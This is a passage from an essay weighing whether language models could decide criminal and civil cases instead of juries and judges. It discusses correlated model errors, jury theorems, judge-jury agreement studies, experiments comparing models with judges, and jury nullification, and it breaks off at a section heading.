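*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used similar pairs and some newer models. Its main panel of ten "judges" consisted of five small models, each with two sets of instructions. The panel's error correlation was 0.21, which made it worth about 3.5 independent votes. The paper also tested three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from the same three companies as the chatbots on the North Carolina jury. These were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

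More independence doesn't always mean better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weak ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes. Its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three strong models alone. On a second set of questions, where the strong models were only slightly better than the weak ones, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0.

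The pattern holds across many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the closest test to legal work, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

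Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Exam writers try to make one wrong answer tempting, and people often choose it too. These studies show that models share many errors, but without the same figures for people, they don't show that models share more errors than jurors do.

### What jurors have in common

Jurors are not independent in Condorcet's sense either, because they all hear the same witnesses. In 1985 a North Carolina jury convicted Ronald Cotton of rape after the victim confidently identified him. He won a new trial, but a second jury convicted him in 1987. DNA evidence cleared him in 1995 and matched another man. All 24 jurors had reached the wrong verdict, and a hundred more who heard the same witness might well have done so too.

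The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version of the theorem that allows for this by assuming that jurors judge the evidence independently, but that the evidence sometimes misleads most people who hear it. A larger jury still does better on average, but only up to a limit. If the evidence points the wrong way in 5 of every 100 trials, no jury, however large, can be right in more than 95 per cent of trials. A panel of models that read the same testimony would face a similar limit. Shared evidence is therefore no reason to prefer either people or models, and the comparison depends on how differently the members of each group interpret it.

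People from the same place may interpret evidence in similar ways. If most of a town distrusts a minority, most juries drawn by lot from that town will contain a majority who distrust it. Having twelve members doesn't by itself protect a jury from that prejudice. Models can pick it up too, because they learn from text that people wrote.

Nobody knows how strongly real jurors' errors are correlated. To calculate this, researchers would need to know the correct verdict and how each juror would have voted alone. They rarely know the first, and jury secrecy usually keeps them from learning the second.

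Jurors also influence one another. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago interviewed jurors from 225 criminal trials to reconstruct their first ballots. When the first ballot produced a majority, the jury returned the majority's verdict about nine times in ten. Most of the other juries failed to agree, and the minority rarely persuaded the majority. They concluded that deliberation seldom changes the result.

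That conclusion may be too strong. Many juries talk for a while before they first vote, so some jurors may have changed their minds by then. We also can't tell from the figures whether jurors were persuaded or pressured. If a juror gives in because it is late on a Friday, the verdict becomes unanimous, but her vote isn't evidence that it is right.

### Does unanimity protect the innocent?

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) presents a mathematical model in which requiring all twelve jurors to agree does not always make an innocent defendant safer. Suppose that each juror forms a private impression that is right 70 per cent of the time, that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and that one juror, Anna, has the impression that the defendant is innocent. Anything short of twelve votes to convict means an acquittal, so Anna's vote matters only if the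 other eleven all vote to convict. If each of them votes according to their own impression, there are eleven impressions of guilt against her one of innocence, and the odds of guilt are about 4,800 to 1. She should therefore vote to convict, even though her own impression is that he is innocent.

But the other jurors can reason the same way, and then their votes no longer show what they thought. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors who privately lean towards innocence sometimes vote to convict, so requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely. A larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

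On a real jury, unlike in this model, Anna can tell the others about her doubts instead of guessing what their votes mean, and a failure to agree usually leads to a new trial, not an acquittal. Peter Coughlan added communication and mistrials to the model in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). He found general conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote against their own view and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

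Laboratory evidence partly supports each side. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each a private clue. Under the unanimity rule, many voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own clue pointed to innocence, much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the prediction fit the groups' decisions less well than it fit the individual votes. According to *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen later said that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than people had thought.

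A court could avoid strategic voting by asking each model for its answer separately. But requiring unanimity would help less than the court might expect. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer to an MNLI question, that answer was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Nine independent voters of similar quality would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

### Counting votes and sharing reasons

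In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) explains why his theory doesn't rely on the jury theorem, which he calls irrelevant to democracy. He doesn't think shared influences are the main difficulty with the theorem. Two voters who listen to the same pundit can still be statistically independent if they are good enough at telling when the pundit is wrong.

Estlund's main objection is that we can't assume voters are more likely to be right than a coin flip. People have systematic views, and a bad system leads them to make the same error repeatedly. A racist voter, for example, may be wrong about nearly every policy that involves race. Estlund also points to the two parties in the US Congress, which vote against each other on many issues. If they always did so, they couldn't both be right more than half the time.

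He adds that it is often unclear what "better than a coin" would mean. Suppose some blind men each touch one part of an animal and have to say whether it is an elephant. "No" covers horses, hippos and every other animal, so if it is an elephant, a man who has felt only its leg would need a strong suspicion to answer "yes" even half the time. Being right half the time would then take more than guessing, even though there are only two possible answers. Political questions are often like this, because a vote against a bridge covers every other way to spend the money.

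These objections apply to juries too, though with less force. Jurors answer a narrower question than voters do, and the judge keeps out some of the evidence most likely to mislead them. But jurors who share a prejudice can still do worse than chance in cases that involve it. And "not guilty" covers every innocent explanation of the evidence, including some that no juror has thought of.

Estlund therefore relies on discussion more than on the number of votes. Suppose three jurors each remember a different detail. One remembers that a neighbour heard the shot at 9.15, another that the defendant's train arrived at 9.10, and the third that the walk from the station takes twenty minutes. No single detail clears him, so if they vote without talking, all three will wrongly vote to convict. If they share what they remember first, they will see that he couldn't have reached the scene by 9.15.

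After this conversation the three jurors are less independent, because they all rely on the same facts, but each is more likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually has this effect, but warns that it can also spread misleading evidence or lead people to rush to follow the first confident speaker. Discussion can also fail because people don't mention what only they know. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave members of small groups different facts about candidates for a student office. The groups often failed to put the facts together and chose a weaker candidate.

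AI models that all receive the full trial record have less new information to exchange than jurors do, partly because they were trained on much of the same text. A nurse on a jury may notice that a witness has described an impossible dose of a drug, and the other eleven jurors learn something when she says so. A good model would probably detect the error without her help, but so would the other models, so discussing it would add little.

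The case for twelve people is stronger when the evidence is about how somebody behaved. Jurors who grew up in different places may know different reasons why a 17-year-old would stand and stare during an argument, as Henry Justus did in the mock trial. Models are trained on text about many such teenagers, so the jurors' advantage may be small. Jurors can still draw on their own experience when they disagree, but nobody has tested whether this makes their verdicts more accurate.

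Models might still gain from discussion. On 98.4 per cent of questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. Some of the lone correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Discussion might close part of that gap if a model with good reasons could convince the others. ChatGPT changed its answer during the mock trial's exchange, but this does not show that it was persuaded, because jurors also change their votes when they give in to the majority.

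### One model in every court

Suppose that juries and a model each give the wrong verdict in 3 of every 100 trials. Each jury is a new group of people, so many of the juries' mistakes will be scattered across different kinds of defendant, while the model's mistakes may fall on the same kind every time. If the model gives too little weight to alibis from close relatives, an innocent man who was at home with his mother will lose in any court that uses it. He will probably lose on appeal too if the appeal court uses the same model.

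A defendant might be luckier with juries. One sceptical juror could prevent a verdict, and the prosecution would then have to persuade twelve new people. But two defendants facing identical evidence can get different verdicts because they drew different jurors, which is hardly fair to the one who goes to prison.

Kim and colleagues simulated employers who rank the same applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. When all the employers used one model, the other 75 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. When each of 20 employers picked a model at random, about 20 per cent still got none. With random, unrelated rankings, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Using several models therefore restores some of the second chances that applicants lose under a single model, but far from all of them.

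Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that a shared ranking need not hurt applicants on average, because employers fill about the same number of jobs either way. This argument doesn't apply to criminal courts, which have no fixed number of convictions to reach, so convicting one innocent person doesn't spare another.

Defenders of a single model can reply that a repeated error is easier to find and correct. If a model wrongly convicts a few hundred people with the same kind of alibi, a statistician can spot the pattern, whereas a few hundred scattered mistakes would look like bad luck. Engineers could then fix the model, and the courts could run every old file through it again. Nobody can do this for juries, because nobody has a list of the trials in which jurors believed a confident but mistaken witness, or a way to correct all future jurors at once.

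This is a good reply, but it assumes that somebody looks for the pattern and that the courts listen. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices in cases that involved Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Faults in the software could make money appear to be missing when it wasn't. The Post Office told many of the accused that nobody else was having trouble with the system. Finding the faults and getting them accepted took about twenty years. The High Court confirmed them in 2019, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions with a single Act.

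Separate courts did not prevent those convictions, because the evidence in every case came from the same faulty software. If a single model judged cases in every court, the judging itself could have the same fault everywhere, and no other court would reach different verdicts that might raise suspicion. One way to reduce this risk would be to have juries also hear a random sample of the model's cases, and to investigate whenever a jury and the model disagree.

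## Do language models decide cases more accurately than judges and juries?

A panel of models that make the same mistakes could still decide cases more accurately than twelve jurors if each model is right much more often than each juror. Researchers can't test this because they don't have a large set of ordinary trials in which they know for certain whether the defendant was guilty. DNA or a recording sometimes settles a case years later, but those cases are not typical of the ones courts hear.

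*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) separates two meanings of a correct verdict. A verdict can be correct because it applies the law properly to the evidence, or because it matches what the defendant actually did. Suppose a man did steal a car, but the only witness has died and the prosecution can prove very little. A jury that applies the law properly will acquit him, which is correct in the first sense but mistaken in the second. A language model could therefore be more accurate than juries by one measure and less accurate by the other.

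Researchers therefore use other measures that they hope track accuracy, such as how often a model agrees with judges, whether it applies a legal rule as written, whether it decides the same case the same way twice, and whether facts that shouldn't matter change its answer. A bad court can pass several of these tests. For example, a program that convicts everyone would give the same answer each time, regardless of irrelevant facts.

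### Judges and juries at the same trial

The best evidence about people comes from judges who sat through a jury trial and recorded the verdict they would have given. Kalven and Zeisel compared these verdicts with the juries' in 3,576 American trials in the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington DC and Maricopa County, Arizona. The table counts half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

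| Per cent of trials | 1950s | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64 | 62 |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14 | 13 |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19 | 19 |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3 | 6 |

Judges and juries agreed in 78 per cent of the earlier trials and 75 per cent of the later ones. Spencer, who leaves out hung juries, puts the figures at 80 and 77 per cent. But because judges and juries both convict most defendants, they would still have agreed 62 per cent of the time if each had picked verdicts at random while convicting as often as they really do.

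When judge and jury disagreed, the judge was usually harsher. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) confirms that the jury was overwhelmingly the more lenient in such cases. Agreement varied by place, from 64 per cent in Washington to 89 per cent in Maricopa County, where juries were, if anything, slightly harsher than judges.

Much of the disagreement between judges and juries seems to arise because juries require more proof to convict. Eisenberg and colleagues had judges rate the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. At a rating of 4, juries convicted about half the time and judges would have convicted about 65 per cent of the time. At 5, juries convicted in nearly 80 per cent of trials and judges would have done so in over 90 per cent. Yet judges reported a stricter standard than jurors did in an older survey that the paper cites. On average, the 106 judges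 surveyed put "beyond reasonable doubt" at a probability of 89 per cent, and the 25 jurors put it at 79 per cent.

Two courts can be equally good at telling the guilty from the innocent and still convict at different rates, because one requires more proof. A developer who scores language models by their agreement with judges will tend to pick one that convicts on weaker evidence than a jury would accept, and may mistake that agreement for accuracy.

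Spencer used the same trials to estimate how often juries are right, without assuming that the judge is. Suppose that judge and jury each reach the correct verdict with probability p, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this equal to 77 per cent gives p = 0.87, or about one wrong verdict in eight. (The equation's other solution, 0.13, would mean that judges and juries were both wrong in most trials.) The same calculation for the 1950s trials gives 0.89.

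The true figures are probably lower. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, and a confident but mistaken witness, like the one who identified Ronald Cotton, can mislead both. Some of their agreement is therefore shared error, which the formula partly treats as accuracy. If judges are more accurate than juries, the estimate for juries falls further.

With stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated the two kinds of error separately. Juries in the later trials convicted about 25 per cent of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted about 14 per cent of those who were guilty. The first figure means 250 of every 1,000 innocent defendants, whereas the invented comparison between a jury and a machine court assumed 30. That estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of seven percentage points, and the four courts were not a random sample. Judges came out slightly more accurate overall, but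 they would have convicted innocent people more often than the juries did.

In the main experiments, researchers give language models written cases and compare their answers with those of people who read the same material. These comparisons do not estimate whether the models decide cases more accurately than judges and juries.

### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal, with some details changed. The four versions of the file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and included an earlier ruling that either supported the conviction or counted against it. Law professors they surveyed expected the earlier ruling to matter more than the portrayal.

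Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that 31 judges decided an appeal according to their sympathies rather than the law. When the researchers gave the same appeal to 91 students from elite law schools, the students followed the law instead.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They found that the earlier ruling strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not, so it behaved like the students. None of the prompts they tried made it act more like the judges.

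The experiment shows that GPT-4o ignored something it should have ignored, which counts in its favour, but not that it decided more appeals correctly than the judges did. Nobody knows the right outcome of the appeal. The sample was also very small, with 31 judges spread over four versions, or about eight for each. And the earlier ruling was weak by design, so a judge who gave it little weight may have read it well.

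The legal question in the next experiment had a clearer answer. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges to decide a claim arising from a car accident. Two people who live in one state, Kansas or Nebraska, crash in the other, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies. The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here points to the state where both people live. The choice matters because only one of the two states caps the damages. Klerman and Spamann also varied which party was more sympathetic.

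The judges had 50 minutes and followed the law 52 per cent of the time. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the case to language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, but some other models did not.

The judges probably didn't decide at random, even though their score of 52 per cent is close to what coin tosses would produce. The law called for the cap in about half of the versions, so a judge who always gave the injured person full compensation would also be right about half the time. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann note that many judges did choose full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, add that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to use the place of the accident instead. They found no bias towards the more sympathetic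 party, so sympathy may not generally sway judges as it did in the war-crimes appeal.

Some of the departures may also be defensible. The "most significant relationship" standard leaves room for discretion, and although Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, they concede that a judge may have been using that discretion. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner wondered whether the models' strictness was a strength. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students apply the law in the same rigid way and asked the audience whether they would want students as judges.

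There is one more reason for caution. A draft of the accident study was public by January 2021, so GPT-5 may have met a discussion of the case, and of the right answer, in its training data. I doubt that this explains a perfect score

 on its own, because the rules are short and nobody disputes the facts. For a question of this kind, the evidence favours the models. A federal judge would normally have law clerks to check the point, but a litigant whose judge gets it wrong still has to pay for an appeal.

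### Consistent sentences

Sentences can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was. The paper treats this closeness as a sign of greater accuracy.

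Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always prints "7 years" is only one year off, so it is closer to that average than the judges typically are. But if the right sentence was 3 years, the program is less accurate than the judges, because it is wrong by 4 years and they are wrong by 3.4 on average.

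The paper's argument still has some force. A program that printed exactly 6 years, the judges' average, could never do worse than the average judge, whatever the right sentence was, because averaging partly cancels out the errors of judges who are too harsh and those who are too lenient. The closer a model comes to that average, the safer it is to infer that the model does no worse than the average judge. But if nearly all judges sentence some kind of offender too harshly, a model that matches their average will do so too and still get a perfect score on this test.

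The finding about variation is easier to accept, because one model answering repeatedly should vary less than 123 different people. It still matters, because two defendants who did the same thing can now get very different sentences from different judges.

### Contracts with a hidden clause

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, found a way to test legal judgement against a known answer. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. In one, an agency books an artist for a show, the artist gets hurt and the show never happens. Does the agency still earn its commission? Readers chose among four answers, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. (The hidden clause said yes, unless the agency had been grossly negligent.)

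Across three such disputes, 465 members of the public were right 55 per cent of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59 per cent of the time. Six language models averaged 88 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got every answer right, and the weakest model, GLM 5.1, got 70 per cent right. Differences in patience may explain part of the gap, since the members of the public were paid about $12 an hour to read long contracts online.

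A further test used 119 recent contracts, and the models recovered the hidden clause 87 per cent of the time. Companies had filed 112 of these contracts after GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished training, so neither model could have memorised them. Both models did as well on those as on the rest. This result is therefore stronger evidence of accuracy than the result from the car accident case.

The models also disagreed with one another less than people did, but they sometimes agreed on wrong answers. All six missed the same five contracts, and on two of these they all chose the same wrong answer. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.54, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, their six votes were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes.

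In each of the five contracts where the models shared a mistake, the hidden clause reversed the usual practice. One licence, for example, let the buyer transfer its rights to anyone without asking the owner. The models were right 93.6 per cent of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual legal or commercial default, and 59.8 per cent of the time when it went against the default. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

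Relying on several models could therefore mislead a court most when a party had bargained for something unusual. All the models might agree against her, and the judge might take their agreement as confirmation. The models still did better on unusual clauses than the people had done on the original three disputes, though the contracts were different.

Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as evidence that either side can challenge, not as a replacement for the judge. They acknowledge that a clause somebody wrote and a researcher hid may be easier or harder to guess than one the parties never thought about.

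### Wording, victims and advocates

An American appeals judge asked a model whether installing a sunken trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The answer is only useful if it doesn't depend on how he phrased the question. In an early test, Arbel and Hoffman tried 20 rewordings of each of five contract questions. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes how Jonathan Choi, a law professor, extended that test to 2,000 rewordings of each question and found the models unreliable, in ways that differed from one model to another. A model can therefore give very consistent answers when researchers repeat one prompt, but much less consistent answers when two lawyers word the question differently.

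Some models vary widely even on a fixed prompt. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, ran each of several short cases ten times on five models. In a discrimination case against a prestigious company, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. This is hard to reconcile with the steady sentences in the study of retired judges, though damages have no customary range and the two studies used different models and prompts.

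Liu was mainly interested in bias. People tend to rate someone as more moral after learning that she has been a victim, although what happened to her says nothing about her character. In one pair of stories, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. People rate the student's character half a point higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate breaks the iPad. Four of the five models raised the rating by more than that, and Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it the most, by 1.9 points. Liu measured ratings of character, not verdicts, but a court might worry that such a model would believe an accuser too readily.

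Most of the models did better than people at ignoring a company's prestige. In the human research that Liu used for comparison, a prestigious company paid about three times as much as an ordinary one for the same conduct. Four of the models roughly doubled the award or raised it less, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human figure. Each case was run only ten times, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

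Advocates can sway a model too. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups, some using the same models as the writers, then acted as judge. For each decision, the judge read one argument per side, each by a different writer. Writers were assigned to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits of the case mattered.

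The stronger writer won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest writer faced the weakest, it won between 63 and over 90 per cent of the time. It won about 67 per cent of the time when Gemini 3 Pro judged with a large allowance for reasoning, and about 90 per cent when DeepSeek's chat model judged. If litigants could buy access to better models, as they now buy better lawyers, the richer side would gain an advantage unrelated to the merits of the case.

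A judge whom no argument could persuade would be no better, since there would be little point in hearing the parties. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a model may seem hard to persuade only because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. The 63 per cent figure was for GPT-5-nano, a small model set to reason as little as possible, which is unlikely to be the wisest judge of the models tested. The experiment didn't include human judges, who also listen to skilled advocates, so we can't say whether the models are worse.

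### Models that play jurors

The largest test of models as jurors is JuryBench, which Cho-Ying Wu of Bosch published in September 2026 in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* GPT-5.4 invented 500 criminal cases with disputable evidence, and a practising lawyer checked them. In one, a woman has stabbed her partner during an argument and says he had threatened her for weeks. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played twelve jurors with different backgrounds and politics. They decided every case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant, making 432,000 decisions in all.

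A defendant's statement left the verdict unchanged in about 68 to 86 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. When the verdict did change, it often became more severe, and 15 of the 20 models were harsher on average after a statement. With Claude Opus 4.6, a statement led to a milder verdict in 7.9 per cent of comparisons and a more severe one in 13.7 per cent. With Gemini 3 Flash, the verdict was milder in 15.0 per cent and more severe in 5.3 per cent, so whether a defendant should speak would depend on which model was deciding the case.

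Some of these changes may be justified, because a statement can reveal a real defence or contradict the other evidence, and a good juror should respond to either. Others may be ordinary variation between runs.

The simulated jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their own politics, and conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones. Wu sees a resemblance to human juries. But each model had been instructed to play a particular person, such as a liberal law-firm assistant from Chicago, and a model that follows such an instruction well will show the biases it associates with that person. The results are useful to a lawyer rehearsing a trial, but they are much weaker evidence of how a model would decide if a court simply asked it for a fair verdict.

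Developers have since released better models than the ones used in these experiments. The newer models will probably apply rules at least as well, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro already made no mistakes in the accident case. It is less clear that wording, advocacy and shared errors will become smaller problems. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to have more of their mistakes in common.

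### When the facts are in dispute

In the accident case, everybody agrees where the cars collided and where the drivers live, so the judge only has to find the right rule and apply it. In most criminal trials, finding the rule is easier than establishing the facts. In a theft trial, for example, the law is the same whichever witness is lying, and the jury has to work out which one is.

A written summary settles in advance much of what a judge or jury would have to decide about the facts. Whoever writes "the defendant struck the victim after an argument" has already decided that there was an argument and who struck whom. Wu avoided real judgments partly for this reason, because a judge writes one after reaching a decision and selects the facts to fit. A model that predicts the outcome from a judgment may only be picking up hints that the judge left in it.

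JuryBench is closer to a trial because its witnesses can be inconsistent and its evidence incomplete. But its crimes are invented, so a verdict can't be checked against what actually happened. The models also read a short file, without cross-examination or discussion among jurors.

Live testimony may matter less than lawyers think. If people can barely detect lies from a speaker's manner, a model that reads a full transcript loses little by not seeing the witness. The transcript also includes the cross-examination, where a lying witness may contradict herself. This argument for using models is plausible, but experiments so far haven't tested it because they used files of a few pages, not transcripts of several days of testimony.

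Researchers could give models the full transcripts of trials for which they have both the jury's verdict and the judge's private one, and extend Spencer's method to all three verdicts. Old cases that DNA has since settled would be a better check, but the famous ones are useless. A model given the transcript of Ronald Cotton's trial would probably match his name to accounts of his innocence in its training data. Changing the names might not be enough, because so many books and articles describe the details of such cases.

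A safer design would follow Arbel and Hoffman's approach to recent contracts. A court could run a model alongside new trials, seal the model's verdicts, and open each one only after later evidence had settled the case, though the results would take years.

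## Should a decision-maker be able to set the law aside?

In an accuracy test, acquitting someone who broke the law counts as a mistake, but juries sometimes do it on purpose. Jurors who are sure that a woman hid a runaway slave can still find her not guilty because they think the law against hiding him is wicked. This is called nullification, and Eisha Jain doubted that the chatbots in the North Carolina mock trial would consider it.

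### How juries came to have this power

Jurors can nullify because an acquittal is almost always final and because they return a general verdict, "guilty" or "not guilty", without giving reasons that would show they ignored the law. English and American judges also can't order a jury to convict, however strong the evidence.

Jurors once risked punishment for acquitting. In August 1670 London officials arrested two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, after Penn preached to a crowd in the street, and charged them with unlawful assembly. When the jurors would not convict, the court locked them up without food and later fined them for the acquittal. One juror, Edward Bushel, went to prison rather than pay. Sir John Vaughan, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, ordered his release. He reasoned that two honest people can hear the same evidence and reach different conclusions, so a judge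 can't know that a juror decided against the evidence. Vaughan was protecting jurors' view of the facts, and he didn't claim that they may reject a law. But his ruling also protected jurors who nullified, because nobody could punish them for their verdict.

Courts seldom tell jurors about nullification, their power to acquit a defendant they believe is guilty. In 1968 Mary Moylan and other protesters against the Vietnam War took 378 files from a draft board in Maryland and burned them with homemade napalm. They admitted it, and their lawyer wanted to tell the jury that it could acquit them anyway. In *United States v. Moylan* (1969), a federal appeals court agreed that juries have this power but held that the trial judge was right to stop the lawyer from mentioning it. Another appeals court later compared nullification to the few miles an hour that police tolerate above a speed limit, since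 drivers would go even faster if signs told them about the tolerance.

Jurors who feel free to depart from the law may not always do so in the defendant's favour. In 1985 the psychologist Irwin Horowitz told some mock juries that they could follow their consciences. These juries were more lenient than others towards a nurse accused of a mercy killing, but harsher towards a drunk driver.

Jurors probably seldom defy the law openly. Kalven and Zeisel concluded from their survey of American trials that jurors' values mostly matter when the evidence is closely balanced. Jurors can then follow their sympathies while believing that they are only weighing the evidence.

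### Fugitive slaves and Emmett Till

Defenders of nullification often begin with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which made it a crime to help people escape from slavery. In February 1851 a crowd pulled Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped from Virginia, out of a Boston courtroom, and he reached Canada. Prosecutors tried several of the rescuers but won no convictions. The captured people themselves had no right to a jury under the Act. Federal commissioners decided their cases alone, and earned ten dollars for sending a person back to slavery and five for setting him free.

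In September 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. A few months later a magazine paid the two men for an account of how they had killed him. The acquittal was final, so the state couldn't try them for the murder again. Some of the jurors later admitted they had believed the men were guilty.

The rules that protected the jurors in Boston also protected those in Mississippi, and it is hard to think of a rule that would protect only good jurors. A court can do more about who sits on the jury. In 1965 another all-white jury, in Lowndes County, Alabama, acquitted the man who shot the civil rights worker Jonathan Daniels. Black residents sued, and the next year a federal court ruled that the county had unconstitutionally kept people off juries because of their race and sex. All twelve jurors must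 agree to acquit in such a trial, so one juror who refuses to excuse a racist murder can prevent an acquittal.

### A general rule and a case nobody foresaw

Aristotle gave the classic argument for letting judges make exceptions to the law. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, and no general wording fits every case. In the *Rhetoric* he imagines a man who strikes someone while wearing a ring and so breaks a law against wounding people with metal. Hardly anyone would think the lawmaker had this man in mind. Aristotle's remedy, which he calls equity, is for the judge to decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known about the case.

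Judges often set the law aside by interpreting its words generously. In 2019 an Irish judge held that people who needed a year of "continuous residence" to become citizens could not spend even one day of it abroad. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading a few months later and accepted a practice that allowed about six weeks of travel.

Nullification can go further than equity in Aristotle's sense. Congress knew that the Fugitive Slave Act would apply to people like Minkins's rescuers. Jurors who refused to convict them were rejecting what Congress wanted, not working out what it would have wanted. The English judge Patrick Devlin defended this kind of refusal too. In *Trial by Jury* (1956), he called each jury a little parliament and argued that juries keep the criminal law close to ordinary people's idea of fairness by refusing to enforce laws that offend it.

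One argument against making exceptions to the law is that people who did the same thing can be treated differently. If two women each help a dying husband to end his life, one may get jurors who pity her and be acquitted, while the other gets jurors who don't and goes to prison. Juries give no reasons, so an appeal court can't compare the two cases. A harsh rule applied without exceptions would at least treat both women alike, and voters could see its effects and demand a change. Exceptions can also keep a bad law in force if juries spare the people they find likeable. Victims have a claim to equal treatment too, which the jury denied to Till's family.

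Consistency is also the main strength of machines. In the sentencing study with retired judges, the models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* that AI in the courts will therefore change what people want from the courts. They expect a shift from "equitable justice", which relies on moral discretion, towards "codified justice", which relies on standard rules. If they are right, people may stop minding the loss of exceptions before anyone has decided whether that loss was wise.

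### Error or well-used discretion?

These arguments help interpret the experiments in which language models followed the law and federal judges often didn't. In the car accident case, many judges seem to have awarded full compensation where the law called for a cap. Klerman and Spamann found no sympathy effect, so those judges may have believed that injured people should recover everything they lost. A legislature that caps damages already knows that some people will get less than they lost, so judges who lift the cap for that reason are overruling the legislature, not practising equity in Aristotle's sense. The Boston jurors also overruled the legislature, but over a much greater wrong.

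The departures in the war-crimes appeal are harder to defend. The judges' decisions followed a portrayal of the defendant that had no bearing on the legal question, and their written reasons didn't mention it. If a judge has a good reason for an exception, she can state it and let the other side answer. Simon (2026) argues in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?* that most American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning, and that the violations are a by-product of the mental processes that make complex decisions possible. On that view, the judges may not have known that the portrayal influenced them, and a judge can hardly use discretion well if she doesn't know she is using it.

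But a model that never departs from the law hasn't shown good judgement either. Both experiments counted following the law as success, so a model that couldn't recognise a good exception would have scored just as well as one that could. Testing for this ability requires cases in which following the law would be unjust.

### What the models did when law and justice conflicted

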